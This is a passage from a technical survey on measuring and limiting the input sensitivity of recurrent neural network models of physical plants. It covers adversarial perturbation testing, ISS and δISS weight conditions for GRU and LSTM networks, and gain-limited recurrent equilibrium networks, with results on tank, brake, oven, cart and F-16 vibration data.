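All the estimates were highest for the shortest sequences and fell to a steady level after about 10 steps. This is because the constant covers pairs of runs that start from different states, and that difference has a large effect on the first outputs before it dies out. The constant for the linear plant with coefficient 0.99 falls in the same way but more slowly, from 0.99 for one step to 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.07 for 1,000 steps. Nearly all of the one-step value comes from the difference in starting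 state.

Errors in the starting state matter for models that restart often. An MPC controller starts its predictions from a new state estimate at every control step, so errors in that estimate still affect much of what the model predicts. Hamelbeck and Schiffer object that earlier methods neglect this effect. The definition by Revay and colleagues does include a term for different starting states, but that term is separate from the gain.

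Two features of the experiment make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The training loss excluded the first 25 samples of each sequence, where the starting state matters most, so training did not reward the networks for responding well there. The constant also adds state errors and inflow errors as if they had the same unit. A hidden state has no physical unit, so it is unclear whether a state error of 0.1 is large or small compared with an inflow error of 0.1. An engineer who knows the typical size of both errors should scale them before computing the bound.

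### Why random testing misleads

Random testing gave lower values than the gradient search, and the gap widened as the sequences grew longer. Even ten million samples are far too few for long signals. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the chance that a random perturbation has at least half its length along a given direction is less than one in $10^{60}$.

For the linear plant over 1,000 samples, the worst perturbation has an amplification of 0.96, but random noise typically has one of about 0.07. Testing more random inputs barely changes the second figure, because nearly all of them give almost the same value. The results of random testing therefore look stable and convincing even when they are too low by a factor of more than ten.

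The three-tank test measures only the final output, and the worst pairs of inputs that the gradient search found differed only in the last few steps. The effect of any earlier difference would have died out by the end. Random noise is spread over the whole sequence, so most of it adds to the size of the perturbation without changing the final output.

### The final output and the whole signal

The constant $L$ in this experiment compares only the final outputs and allows the starting states to differ, while the gain defined earlier compares whole output signals from the same starting state. When the starting states are the same, the linear plant's constant for the final output is 0.07 and its gain is 1. The constant is smaller because a slow plant spreads the effect of a perturbation over hundreds of samples, and the final output is only one of them.

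The constant for the final output directly limits the error at each moment, so it suits a level estimate that must be right at every moment. The gain is the right number when the application depends on the error over a whole manoeuvre, or when the engineer wants to compare the model with a plant whose gain is known.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer also defend their choice by arguing that a ratio for whole signals can hide sensitivity, because it counts late input changes that can't affect early outputs. In their example, input changes of 4 and then 3 produce output changes of 5 and then 0. The whole-signal ratio for this pair of signals is 1, although the first output moved by 5/4 of the change that caused it. But the gain is the largest ratio over all pairs, including one with the same first change and no second change, whose ratio is at least 5/4. So when both constants allow the same differences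 in the starting state, the one for whole signals is never smaller than the one for a single output.

For equal starting states, one can convert the bounds. If $L_t$ bounds the output at time $t$, the gain over $N$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{L_1^2+L_2^2+\dots+L_N^2}.$$

For the linear plant over 1,000 steps, this gives 2.2, while the true value is 0.96. A better method puts the whole output signal into the SDP from the start. It replaces the final output difference with the sum of squares of all output differences and sets $\Delta x(0)$ to zero. A single solution then bounds the gain for the full record and all shorter ones.

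Neither number measures whether the networks responded to the inflows as the tanks would. When the inflow $u$ is steady, the level of the first tank settles at $(u/a)^2$, where $a$ describes the outflow pipe. A small lasting change $d$ in the inflow moves that level by about $2ud/a^2$, so the tank is twice as sensitive at twice the flow. Nguyen and Raff's objection to a single global limit therefore applies here, because a constant large enough for the highest flow lets a network react several times too strongly at low flow.

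## Training methods and weight conditions that make LSTM and GRU models stable

Gradient search and RNN-SDP assess a network after training. If the network reacts too strongly, the engineer has to train another one differently. Some training methods only make strong reactions less likely. Others guarantee that the model is stable by restricting its weights.

### Training on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training puts the search for the worst input inside the training loop:

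$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|S_\theta(u_i+\delta)-y_i\|^2 .$$

For each recorded input $u_i$, the search finds the perturbation that most increases the error at the current weights $\theta$. The optimizer then reduces the error on the perturbed record. A version that needs less computation draws the perturbations at random.

The target $y_i$ is the plant's response to the unperturbed input, so it is correct only if the perturbation corrupts the measurement of the input and not the input itself. If the input really changes, training with this target teaches the model to ignore changes that the plant responds to.

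Even with the correct target, the model learns a weaker response than the plant's. Suppose a plant without memory has gain 1, and its measured input contains random sensor noise with half the signal's standard deviation. The linear model with the smallest average error has a gain of $1/(1+0.5^2)=0.8$, so it underestimates every real change by 20 percent.

In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) trained LSTM networks to predict the levels of two simulated tanks one step ahead from the control input and noisy readings of both levels. In some training runs, they added random false pulses to the readings but kept the true levels as targets. Each pulse lasted ten steps, and pulses occurred about once per 1,000 steps. They then tested the networks with both readings too high for about ten steps.

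Training on pulses of up to 10 units cut the recovery time after a false reading of 1 unit to about a fifth of the ordinary network's. Recovery time runs from the end of the disturbance until the output stays within a set tolerance of its undisturbed course. However, the output also moved further during the disturbance, by up to 0.26 instead of 0.03 for a false reading of 1 unit, and by up to 5.88 instead of 1.23 for one of 9 units. A plausible reason is that the ordinary network relied more on its memory, so false readings had little effect on it but the effect lasted.

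Training a model on perturbed inputs also does not prove that it will withstand other perturbations. Anand and Pappas retrained their electricity forecaster on attacked data, and attacks on it still worked.

### A penalty that allows for normal variation

Nguyen and Raff treat adversarial error in regression as numerical instability, in which a small change to an algorithm's input greatly changes its result. This nearly restates the definition of an adversarial example, but it led them to a useful penalty. They first considered adding the average of $(f(u_i+\delta)-f(u_i))^2$ over random perturbations $\delta$ to the training loss. That penalty discourages the model from responding to any change in its input, even when it should respond.

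Their solution was to estimate from the data how much reaction is normal. For each training point $u_i$ with target $y_i$, they find the nearest other training point $u_j$. The penalty counts a perturbation only if

$$|f(u_i+\delta)-f(u_i)|>|y_i-y_j| .$$

The permitted size of $\delta$ is proportional to the distance between $u_i$ and $u_j$, so the model can react strongly where neighbouring targets differ a lot but has to be flatter elsewhere.

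Tests of the penalty covered six regression targets and used small networks with one hidden layer and no memory. The attack could change each normalized input by up to 0.1. The penalty gave the lowest error under attack on five of the six targets. On Boston house prices, it reduced the mean squared error under attack from 48.9 to 25.0 and left the error on clean data almost unchanged. On medical scans, it reduced the error under attack from 522 to 321 but raised the clean error from 94 to 145.

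The naval gas turbine data, which come closest to a virtual sensor, gave a weaker result. With the penalty, the error under attack for the turbine's decay fell only from 0.0132 to 0.0127, less than the variation between repeated training runs. It was still almost 80 times the clean error.

The method is unlikely to work unchanged on recurrent models. If each training point is a record of 1,000 samples, even the nearest other record may be far away, so the difference between their outputs is weak evidence of the effect of a small perturbation. Random perturbations also miss slow drift, just as random testing does. The method would also need more computation, because Nguyen and Raff used 100 random perturbations per training point, and each would require simulating the whole record again.

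### The norm condition for a plain network

For the plain network $x(t+1)=\tanh(Ax(t)+Bu(t)+b)$, a simple condition on the weights proves stability. Since tanh never enlarges a difference, two runs with the same input satisfy

$$|\Delta x(t+1)|\le|A\,\Delta x(t)|\le\|A\|\,|\Delta x(t)| .$$

If $\|A\|<1$, the network is contracting. With output $y=Cx$, its gain is at most $\|B\|\|C\|/(1-\|A\|)$.

To impose the condition during training, one can add a penalty to the loss:

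$$\text{mean squared error}+\lambda\max\{0,\ \|A\|-1+\varepsilon\}.$$

The penalty is zero when the norm is at most $1-\varepsilon$. Above that, the penalty's gradient lowers the largest singular value of $A$. Hamelbeck and Schiffer used a penalty on this norm for their three-tank networks. Training can still produce a network that violates the condition if the violation reduces the squared error enough, so the engineer has to recompute the norm after training.

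The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which has a norm of about 2.1 and therefore fails. Now measure the second state in units ten times smaller, so that its numerical value is ten times larger. In the new units, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

with a norm of about 0.61. Tanh acts on each state separately and still multiplies each difference by a factor between 0 and 1, whatever the unit. Every step therefore shrinks the rescaled difference to at most 0.61 of its size, and the tanh network is contracting. In the original units, a difference can grow temporarily before it shrinks.

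A norm penalty would force the 2 in this matrix below 0.75. Training could compensate with larger input or output weights, but tanh would then flatten at different signal levels. A better test is to find the most favourable scaling of the states by solving a small semidefinite program.

A model can pass the norm test and still have the wrong sensitivity. If the input enters the second state and the output is the first, the network above has a gain of exactly 8, but the norm formula gives a limit of about 26 after rescaling. The linear model with coefficient 0.999 also passes the test, although its gain is ten times the plant's.

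### Conditions for a GRU

In a gated network, the factors that multiply the state also depend on the state. A GRU computes

$$x^+=z\circ x+(1-z)\circ g,\qquad g=\tanh(W_gu+U_g(r\circ x)+b_g).$$

Here $x^+$ is the next state, $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $g$ is the new candidate state, $z$ is the update gate, and $r$ is the reset gate. Each gate is a sigmoid $\sigma$ of its own weighted inputs, for example $r=\sigma(W_ru+U_rx+b_r)$.

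Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, assume that all inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the state starts in that range, it stays there. No entry of the reset gate can then exceed

$$\bar\sigma_r=\sigma\big(\|[\,W_r\ \ U_r\ \ b_r\,]\|_\infty\big),$$

where the infinity norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The limit $\bar\sigma_z$ for the update gate has the same form, and $\bar g$ is the corresponding limit for the candidate, with tanh in place of the sigmoid.

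Their condition for ISS is

$$\|U_g\|_\infty\,\bar\sigma_r<1 .$$

The left side limits how strongly the old state can carry over into the candidate. If it is below 1, the candidate is smaller than the old state, apart from the effects of the input and the bias, and the next state is an average of the two. The update gate affects only how fast the state shrinks, so it does not appear in the condition.

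For δISS, the difference between two runs has three sources. The old states differ, the candidates differ, and the two runs mix state and candidate in different proportions. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4, so a state difference of size $d$ changes the update gate by at most $\tfrac14\|U_z\|_\infty d$. This change multiplies the gap between state and candidate, which is at most $1+\bar g$. Adding the three contributions and dividing by $1-\bar\sigma_z$ gives the published condition:

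$$\|U_g\|_\infty\Big(\bar\sigma_r+\tfrac14\|U_r\|_\infty\Big)+\frac{1+\bar g}{4(1-\bar\sigma_z)}\|U_z\|_\infty<1 .$$

The last term is a problem for slow plants, because a state with a long memory needs an update gate near 1. If $\bar\sigma_z=0.99$, the condition requires $\|U_z\|_\infty$ to be below 0.04 even when every other term is zero, so the update gate can hardly depend on the state.

The gate limits can also be far too high. Suppose the reset gate has a bias of −3 and all its other weights are zero. Its value is then always about 0.05, but the formula uses the absolute value of the bias and gives a limit of 0.95. With $\|U_g\|_\infty=1.5$, this limit makes the left side of the ISS condition 1.43, so the network fails the condition. With the gate's actual value, the left side would be about 0.07.

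### Conditions for an LSTM

An LSTM has a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$:

$$c^+=f\circ c+i\circ g,\qquad h^+=o\circ\tanh(c^+).$$

The forget gate $f$, the input gate $i$ and the output gate $o$ have limits $\bar\sigma_f$, $\bar\sigma_i$ and $\bar\sigma_o$ of the same kind as in the GRU. The new content $g$ again depends on the hidden state through a matrix $U_g$. De Carli and colleagues prove ISS if

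$$\bar\sigma_f+\bar\sigma_i\|U_g\|_\infty<1 .$$

The first term is the part of the cell state that the forget gate keeps, and the second is the part that can return through the hidden state and the new content. An older condition uses the ordinary matrix norm instead of the infinity norm and multiplies the second term by $\bar\sigma_o$, because the hidden state also passes through the output gate. Omitting $\bar\sigma_o$ keeps the output gate's weights out of the training penalty but makes the condition stricter for the same norm.

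For δISS, the cell states and hidden states of two runs have to approach each other together. Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*, collect the ways in which a hidden-state difference can change the next cell state in one number:

$$\bar\alpha=\tfrac14\bar c\,\|U_f\|+\bar\sigma_i\|U_g\|+\tfrac14\bar g\,\|U_i\| .$$

The three terms describe the effect through the forget gate, the new content and the input gate. The largest possible cell-state entry is $\bar c=\bar\sigma_i\bar g/(1-\bar\sigma_f)$, the sum of a geometric series in which the forget gate keeps as much as it can. The effect through the output gate is at most $q=\tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\|U_o\|$. Their two inequalities are

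$$\bar\sigma_f+\bar\sigma_o\bar\alpha+q-\bar\sigma_fq<1,\qquad \bar\sigma_fq<1 .$$

The first can be rearranged to

$$\bar\sigma_o\bar\alpha<(1-\bar\sigma_f)(1-q).$$

The left side can't be negative, so $q$ must be below 1, and the second inequality therefore follows from the first.

Long memory restricts the weights even more here than in the GRU. With $\bar\sigma_f=0.99$, the right side is at most 0.01, while the factor $1/(1-\bar\sigma_f)$ in $\bar c$ makes the first term of $\bar\alpha$ a hundred times larger. If $\bar g=0.8$, the norm of $U_f$ must be below 0.002. In general, the permitted norm falls with the square of $1-\bar\sigma_f$.

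A network with several LSTM or GRU layers is stable if every layer meets its own stability condition, because each layer's output is the next layer's input.

### Checking and imposing the conditions

Checking a trained network requires only a few matrix norms, which takes much less computation than solving an SDP over many time steps. One can impose a condition during training by writing it as $\nu<0$ and adding a penalty that increases with $\nu$. In their review, Bonassi and colleagues suggest a steep penalty when $\nu$ is positive and a small reward when it is negative, so that training keeps moving the network away from the limit. They also point out that training should not stop until the inequality holds.

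De Carli and colleagues added a margin of 0.05 to their ISS condition. Every 25 training steps, they checked the validation error and the condition, and saved the weights only if the error had improved and every layer met the condition. The saved network therefore meets the condition even if later training produces weights that violate it.

### Tighter gate limits

The LSTM conditions above are stricter than necessary, partly because they assume that hidden-state entries can be as large as 1, although they can't exceed $\bar\sigma_o\tanh(\bar c)$. Yoshihara and colleagues insert this smaller value into the formulas for the gate limits. This lowers the gate limits, which in turn lowers the limit on the hidden state, and the step can be repeated. Their formulas also keep the sign of a gate's bias, so a negative bias lowers that gate's limit. The result holds only for starting states within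 the smaller limits, which always include the zero state.

For example, an LSTM with one unit, recurrent weights of 0.6, input weights of 0.1, no biases and inputs between −1 and 1 fails the rearranged δISS condition at first, because the left side is 0.45 and the right side is only 0.29. But the hidden state can't exceed 0.56. With this limit, the left side becomes 0.32 and the right side 0.36, so the network passes after a single round.

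Yoshihara and colleagues tested 20 random one-unit LSTMs. After 20 rounds, the value that must be below 1 to meet the stability condition had fallen by 32 percent on average, and all 20 networks met the condition. The improvement was much smaller for the 22-unit two-tank network.

A δISS proof also gives a bound on how far an input perturbation can move the state, but this bound can be very loose. For the one-unit example, the tighter formulas give a bound of 1.36 times the size of the perturbation. A small lasting change in the input moves the hidden state by about 0.07 times the size of that change near rest, and by 0.13 times at the highest permitted input. In their review, Bonassi and colleagues suggest computing less conservative bounds from many simulated trajectories, although the results are estimates and not certified bounds.

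### Recovery time and the size of the error

The δISS proof also gives an upper bound on the recovery time. When a disturbance ends, the states of two LSTM runs differ by at most the largest distance between two permitted states, and an upper bound on their difference then shrinks exponentially. Yoshihara and colleagues calculate from the weights alone when this bound falls below the tolerance. To shorten the recovery time, they add a training penalty that applies when $\rho$, the factor by which the bound is multiplied at each step, exceeds $1-\varepsilon$.

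For networks trained on the two tanks with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.5, a larger $\varepsilon$ tended to shorten the recovery time but increase the prediction error. After a false reading of 1 unit, a network trained with $\varepsilon=0.05$ recovered in about 4 percent of the time the ordinary network needed and a fifth of the time the best pulse-trained network needed. The limit on its recovery time calculated from the weights was about 22 times the measured time.

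The ordinary network had a $\rho$ of about 150 billion, and the proof only works for values below 1. The network still recovered from every disturbance in the test, so a failed check is very weak evidence that a network is unstable.

The penalized network deviated further during the disturbance than the ordinary one. With a false reading of 1 unit, its largest deviation was 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network. With a false reading of 9 units, it was 2.80, compared with 1.23. An engineer who needs the predicted level to stay within 0.1 of the undisturbed prediction would choose the ordinary network for the smaller disturbance, even though it recovers much more slowly. Adversarial examples concern the size of the error, and recovery time measures only how long it lasts.

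### A brake and an oven

Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues tested their δISS condition on a real brake-by-wire system, whereas the two tanks were simulated. In the brake, an electric motor moves a piston that builds hydraulic pressure. A very long pipe connected the cylinder to the brake caliper, so the pressures at its two ends behaved differently. The network had to calculate both pressures from the piston position. The data came from six 180-second runs, sampled 200 times per second, in which the motor current jumped at random between 0 and 10 amperes.

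An LSTM with two layers of eight units reached a fit of 88.6 percent in simulation, where 100 percent is perfect, and reproduced the delay between the cylinder pressure and the caliper pressure. A linear model had larger steady-state errors and sometimes predicted negative pressures. The experiment shows that a provably stable network can model this brake well. Bonassi and colleagues did not compare the network with an LSTM trained without the stability condition, so the experiment does not show how much the condition reduced accuracy.

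The oven study by De Carli and colleagues does include this comparison. They recorded 12 experiments on the real oven, each lasting 2 to 7.5 hours and sampled every 30 seconds. The seven inputs described the heaters, the grid voltage, the fans and the arrival of bottles, and the outputs were 12 temperatures. They used nine experiments for training, two for validation and one for testing.

The LSTM and GRU trained with the ISS penalty both fitted the test data better than the same networks trained without it, and all four did better than a physics-based model with 74 parameters. De Carli and colleagues suggest that promoting stability helps the networks generalize. However, they chose the layer sizes and learning rates for the penalized networks and reused them for the unpenalized ones, which may have put the latter at a disadvantage. They also used only one test experiment, which is too little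 to distinguish a general benefit from chance.

### Do stable models lose accuracy?

Miller and Hardt claim that stable recurrent models lose little accuracy compared with unrestricted ones. Bonassi and colleagues note in their GRU paper that Miller and Hardt also derived stability conditions as inequalities on the weights. The oven results fit Miller and Hardt's claim, although the comparison has weaknesses. On the two tanks, the mildest penalty raised the mean absolute error from 0.007 to 0.010, a large relative increase but a small one on levels scaled from 0 to 10.

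The strongest evidence against a general claim comes from tasks that need long memory. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, the contracting LSTM failed to generate a sine wave or remember the order of two symbols. Yoshihara and colleagues also expect larger losses on tasks that depend more on long-term memory.

The loss can have two causes. If the effects of the plant's past never fade, any contracting model that runs on inputs alone will be wrong, whichever test the engineer uses. Bonassi and colleagues therefore advise checking that the plant's recorded trajectories look stable before imposing stability on the model. If those effects fade slowly, an accurate stable model may exist but fail a conservative test, as the matrix with norm 2.1 did, and training with the penalty then needlessly excludes that model.

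Miller and Hardt's claim is therefore plausible for plants in which the effect of past inputs fades quickly, such as the brake, but doubtful for slow ones. A fair test would use a slow but stable plant, tune the restricted and unrestricted networks separately, and repeat the training several times. None of the three studies on the brake, the oven and the tanks did all of this.

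## Networks built with a fixed sensitivity limit, and the cost in accuracy

The stability conditions for LSTM and GRU models restrict the networks' weights but don't let an engineer set a particular gain. An engineer can instead choose the gain first and build a network that can't exceed it, whatever the training data. Revay and colleagues did this for recurrent networks in 2020, and the later designs in this section extend their method.

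### A linear system in a loop with neurons

The method splits the network into a linear system and a set of neurons:

$$x(t+1)=Ax+B_1w+B_2u,\qquad v=C_1x+D_{12}u+b,\qquad y=C_2x+D_{21}w+D_{22}u,\qquad w=\tanh(v).$$

The linear system computes the neurons' inputs $v$ and receives their outputs $w$. If $B_1$ and $D_{21}$ are zero, the neurons have no effect and the model is linear. If $A$ and $B_2$ are zero and $B_1$ is the identity matrix, the model is a plain recurrent network. Any activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1 can replace tanh.

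Unlike RNN-SDP, which unrolls the network over the whole record, the method of Revay and colleagues needs only one time step, because it uses a storage function

$$V(t)=\Delta x(t)^\top P\,\Delta x(t),$$

where $\Delta x$ is the difference between the states of two runs and $P$ has only positive eigenvalues. $V$ measures how much of the earlier input differences the state still holds. Suppose that at every step

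$$V(t+1)-V(t)\le\gamma|\Delta u|^2-\frac1\gamma|\Delta y|^2 .$$

Adding these inequalities over time cancels every value of $V$ except the first and the last. The first is zero if both runs start from the same state, and the last can't be negative. This leaves $\|\Delta y\|\le\gamma\|\Delta u\|$, so the gain is at most $\gamma$.

For the linear plant $x(t+1)=0.99x(t)+0.01u(t)$, whose output is its state, $P=100$ works. Multiplying out gives

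$$100\,\Delta x(t+1)^2-100\,\Delta x(t)^2=\Delta u^2-\Delta y^2-0.99\,(\Delta u-\Delta x)^2 .$$

The last term can only lower the right side, so the gain is at most 1. The worst perturbation is a constant offset that lasts long enough for the state to settle, because then $\Delta x=\Delta u$ and the last term is zero.

For a network with neurons, the proof uses the same fact about tanh as RNN-SDP: $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)\ge0$ for every neuron. Take $x(t+1)=\tanh(0.5x(t)+u(t))$ with $y=x$, and choose $P=1$. Since the slope of tanh is at most 1,

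$$\Delta x(t+1)^2\le(0.5\Delta x+\Delta u)^2=\Delta x^2+2\Delta u^2-\tfrac12\Delta x^2-(\Delta u-\tfrac12\Delta x)^2 .$$

This is the required inequality with $\gamma=2$. No smaller $\gamma$ would work, because a small lasting input change near zero shifts the state by twice its size.

### The inequality for a whole network

With many neurons, each one gets a weight $\lambda_i>0$. It is enough to find $P$ and weights such that

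$$V(t+1)-V(t)+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)\le\gamma|\Delta u|^2-\frac1\gamma|\Delta y|^2$$

for all values of $\Delta x$, $\Delta w$ and $\Delta u$. For real runs the sum is never negative, so removing it leaves the inequality true. Both sides are quadratic, which turns the condition into one about a matrix. With $\Lambda$ as the diagonal matrix of the weights,

$$\begin{pmatrix}P&-C_1^\top\Lambda&0\\-\Lambda C_1&2\Lambda&-\Lambda D_{12}\\0&-D_{12}^\top\Lambda&\gamma I\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}A^\top\\B_1^\top\\B_2^\top\end{pmatrix}P\begin{pmatrix}A^\top\\B_1^\top\\B_2^\top\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}-\frac1\gamma\begin{pmatrix}C_2^\top\\D_{21}^\top\\D_{22}^\top\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}C_2^\top\\D_{21}^\top\\D_{22}^\top\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}$$

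must have only positive eigenvalues. The same condition makes the network contracting, because without an input difference $V$ then shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step.

A plain network with 10 states and 3 inputs gives a matrix with 23 rows, compared with 1,310 for RNN-SDP over 100 steps, and the result holds for records of any length. However, the smaller problem must use the same $P$ and the same set of weights at every step, so its bound can be looser on short records.

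### Keeping the limit during training

For a trained network, finding $P$ and $\Lambda$ is a convex problem. During training the network's own matrices also change, and the condition contains products such as $A^\top PA$ in which both factors are unknown. Even for linear models, the set of stable matrices isn't convex. The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* gives the example

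$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two stable models can each have a largest eigenvalue of 0.5 while their average has one of 1.25 and is unstable. An optimizer that moves in a straight line between such models can therefore pass through unstable ones.

The remedy is to write the model with a redundant matrix $E$, as $Ex(t+1)=Fx(t)+\dots$, so that $A=E^{-1}F$. A linear model with one state shows why this helps. Require

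$$(2E-P)\,P>F^2,\qquad P>0 .$$

The left side equals $E^2-(E-P)^2$, which is at most $E^2$, so $F^2<E^2$ and the coefficient $F/E$ lies between −1 and 1. In matrix form, the original inequality is linear in $E$, $F$ and $P$, so the average of two permitted choices is also permitted. The same substitution works for the full network. The permitted set still contains every stable linear model.

Revay and colleagues kept their training inside the permitted set by adding a barrier to the loss, a term that grows without limit as an eigenvalue of the matrix approaches zero. They also had to check that each step stayed inside the set. One pass through the training data took 37.6 seconds, compared with 18.7 for an LSTM and 10.1 for a plain network.

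### Four carts at untried amplitudes

The first test used the chain of four carts described earlier. Its nonlinear springs became four times as stiff once the displacement exceeded 1 metre. Revay and colleagues trained all the models, each with ten states, on forces with a standard deviation of 3 newtons, then tested them on 300 new input signals at each of several amplitudes.

Every model was most accurate near the training amplitude. At other amplitudes, errors rose quickly for the LSTM and the unrestricted plain network, and much more slowly for the contracting networks. The new network without a prescribed gain limit had the lowest error at every amplitude. At 10 newtons it still followed the measured position, while the LSTM and the plain network were far off for long stretches.

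Part of this advantage may be unrelated to stability. An LSTM's hidden state can't exceed 1, so its predicted position has a fixed maximum, which puts it at a disadvantage when the test forces are three times as large as the training forces. The plain network is a fairer comparison because it used the ReLU activation, which has no upper limit, as did two older kinds of contracting network in the test. Those two also handled new amplitudes better than the plain network did, which supports the claim that contraction helped, at least on a stable plant.

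However, the benefit came from contraction, not from a low gain limit. When Revay and colleagues also prescribed a limit, they could trade accuracy at the training amplitude for lower sensitivity. One of their limits was 3 metres per newton, which is probably below the plant's own gain, judging by the spring constants. The paper lists four springs for four carts, so presumably one spring ties the chain to a fixed point. In that case a small constant force moves the last cart by at least 4 metres per newton, because even the stiffest of the four springs changes length by that much.

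This shortfall has a limited effect because the springs are soft only for small forces. If the stiffest spring holds the chain, changing the force from −0.25 to +0.25 newtons eventually moves the last cart by 2 metres. With a limit of 3, the model's prediction can change by only 1.5 metres, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 metres at one of the two forces. A constant force of 3 newtons moves the cart by 3.75 metres, so the unavoidable error is about 7 percent of a typical displacement. Resonance could raise the plant's gain further, but the experiment did not measure this effect.

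### Recurrent equilibrium networks

In 2021, Revay and colleagues removed the need for a barrier and made the network more flexible. Their recurrent equilibrium network (REN) lets the neurons feed each other within a single time step:

$$w=\tanh(D_{11}w+C_1x+D_{12}u+b).$$

The vector $w$ now appears on both sides of the equation, so the network has to solve for it at each step. With a suitable $D_{11}$, one group of neurons feeds the next, and the equation reproduces an ordinary deep network.

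Such an equation can have several solutions. For one neuron, $w=\tanh(2w)$ has the solutions 0 and about ±0.96, so the model's output isn't defined. If the 2 is replaced by a number below 1, only one solution remains. For many neurons, the solution is unique if $2\Lambda-\Lambda D_{11}-D_{11}^\top\Lambda$ has only positive eigenvalues. This matrix is a block of the matrix inequality for a REN, so the solution is unique for any network that satisfies the inequality.

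To avoid constraints during training, the REN uses the fact that $X^\top X+\epsilon I$ has only positive eigenvalues for every matrix $X$ and every small positive $\epsilon$. The method sets the matrix in the stability condition equal to this expression and reads the network's weights off its blocks. For the linear model with one state, write

$$X^\top X+\epsilon I=\begin{pmatrix}h_{11}&h_{12}\\h_{12}&h_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

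Setting $P=h_{22}$, $F=h_{12}$ and $2E-P=h_{11}$ gives the coefficient

$$\frac FE=\frac{2h_{12}}{h_{11}+h_{22}} .$$

For example, when $\epsilon$ is negligible, $X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$ gives $h_{11}=10$, $h_{12}=5$ and $h_{22}=5$, so the coefficient is 2/3. For any choice of entries, the coefficient is in the range from −1 to 1.

For a prescribed gain limit $\gamma$, the formulas have more terms but work the same way. The engineer fixes $\gamma$, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the free numbers in $X$ and a few other matrices. Any values of these numbers give a network that has a gain within the limit, so training can stop at any time without a final check.

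### The F-16 experiment

Revay and colleagues tested the REN on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet on the ground. A shaker on one wing excited the aircraft, and the models had to reproduce the signals of three accelerometers. Each of the seven experiments had 73,728 samples and used a sum of many sines as input, with the amplitude varying between experiments. They trained the models on four experiments and tested them on the other three. Each model had about 118,000 parameters.

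The researchers searched for the worst perturbation by gradient ascent. For four of the models, they also plotted the effect of an adversarial perturbation with a root sum of squares below 0.05. The gains were 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. The paper doesn't state which gain belongs to which model, but its other results make this fairly clear. It describes the plain network and the LSTM as very sensitive, and RENs as typically having about a tenth of the plain network's sensitivity, so 980 probably belongs to the plain network and 290 to the LSTM. The gains of 37 and 8.6 are close to the values found for RENs with limits of 40 and 10.

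With a gain of 980, a perturbation of size 0.05 moves the output by 49. Revay and colleagues scaled the data to a standard deviation of 1, so over 1,024 samples, the record length they used in training, the input has a root sum of squares of about 32 and the three outputs together have a root sum of squares of about 55. If the attacked record was also this long, changing the input by less than 0.2 percent moved the output by almost its normal size.

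The table gives results for RENs in which each neuron receives signals only from earlier ones, so the network can compute the neurons' outputs in order.

| Prescribed gain limit | Largest gain found | NRMSE on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none | 91.0 | 16.2% |

With limits up to 40, the search found gains of 88 to 92 percent of the limit, so the certified bounds are nearly exact and the trained networks are almost as sensitive as the limit allows. With a limit of 100, the search found a gain of only 61, so the limit probably had little effect. RENs with a full matrix $D_{11}$ had slightly higher errors at every limit.

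None of the limits in the table lowered the test error, but much of the other models' sensitivity was unnecessary. The REN without a limit fitted the test data slightly better than the LSTM, although its gain was 91 and the LSTM's was probably 290. Even the REN with a limit of 40 had a lower error than the 2020 design without a limit, whose error was about 24 percent.

Whether a lower limit is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how accurately the input is measured. Assuming one input and three outputs scaled as above, the earlier error bound (ordinary error plus gain times corruption) is the same for limits of 40 and 10 when the corruption is about 0.6 percent of the size of the input. For larger corruptions, the network with the limit of 10 has the smaller error bound, even though its ordinary error is 30 percent.

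### Is the limit below the aircraft's own gain?

The error probably rises at low limits because a structure like an aircraft responds strongly near its resonant frequencies, and a model with a gain limit below the resonant peak can't reproduce that response. Some error is then unavoidable, by the inequality for models that react too little. This explanation is an inference, because Revay and colleagues compared the models with each other and not with a measured gain of the aircraft.

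For comparison, we can calculate the lowest error that a linear model with limited gain can reach on the oscillating system used earlier, which has a gain of 5.2 at its resonance. If the input contains all frequencies equally and the model may have at most half this gain, the best model matches the system wherever the system's gain is below the limit and stays at the limit elsewhere. Its NRMSE is about 32 percent. The error rises to about 58 percent when the limit is a quarter of the resonant gain, and to about 75 percent when it is an eighth.

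On the F-16 data the error also rises each time the limit is halved, but much more gently. It is about 16 percent with no limit, 20.1 percent with a limit of 40, and 30.0 percent with a limit of 10. If the explanation is right, the aircraft must have a gain above 40 at some frequencies, but those frequencies contribute only a modest part of the output. That is plausible for a structure with several resonances of different heights, none of which dominates.

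Accuracy may also fall because a tight limit makes training harder, or because the matrix inequality excludes some accurate networks whose true gain is within the limit. Such exclusions probably matter little at low limits, where the bounds are nearly exact for the networks that training found, although this is weak evidence about networks it couldn't reach.

The existing data could settle much of this. Since the input is a sum of known sines, dividing the output's amplitude by the input's at each frequency estimates the aircraft's gain there. If the estimated peak were only 15, the rise in error between the limits of 40 and 20 would need another cause. If it were 60, the frequency-dependent limits described earlier could avoid most of the loss of accuracy by allowing a high gain only near the resonances. None of the experiments here used such limits.

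### A noisy circuit and a ship

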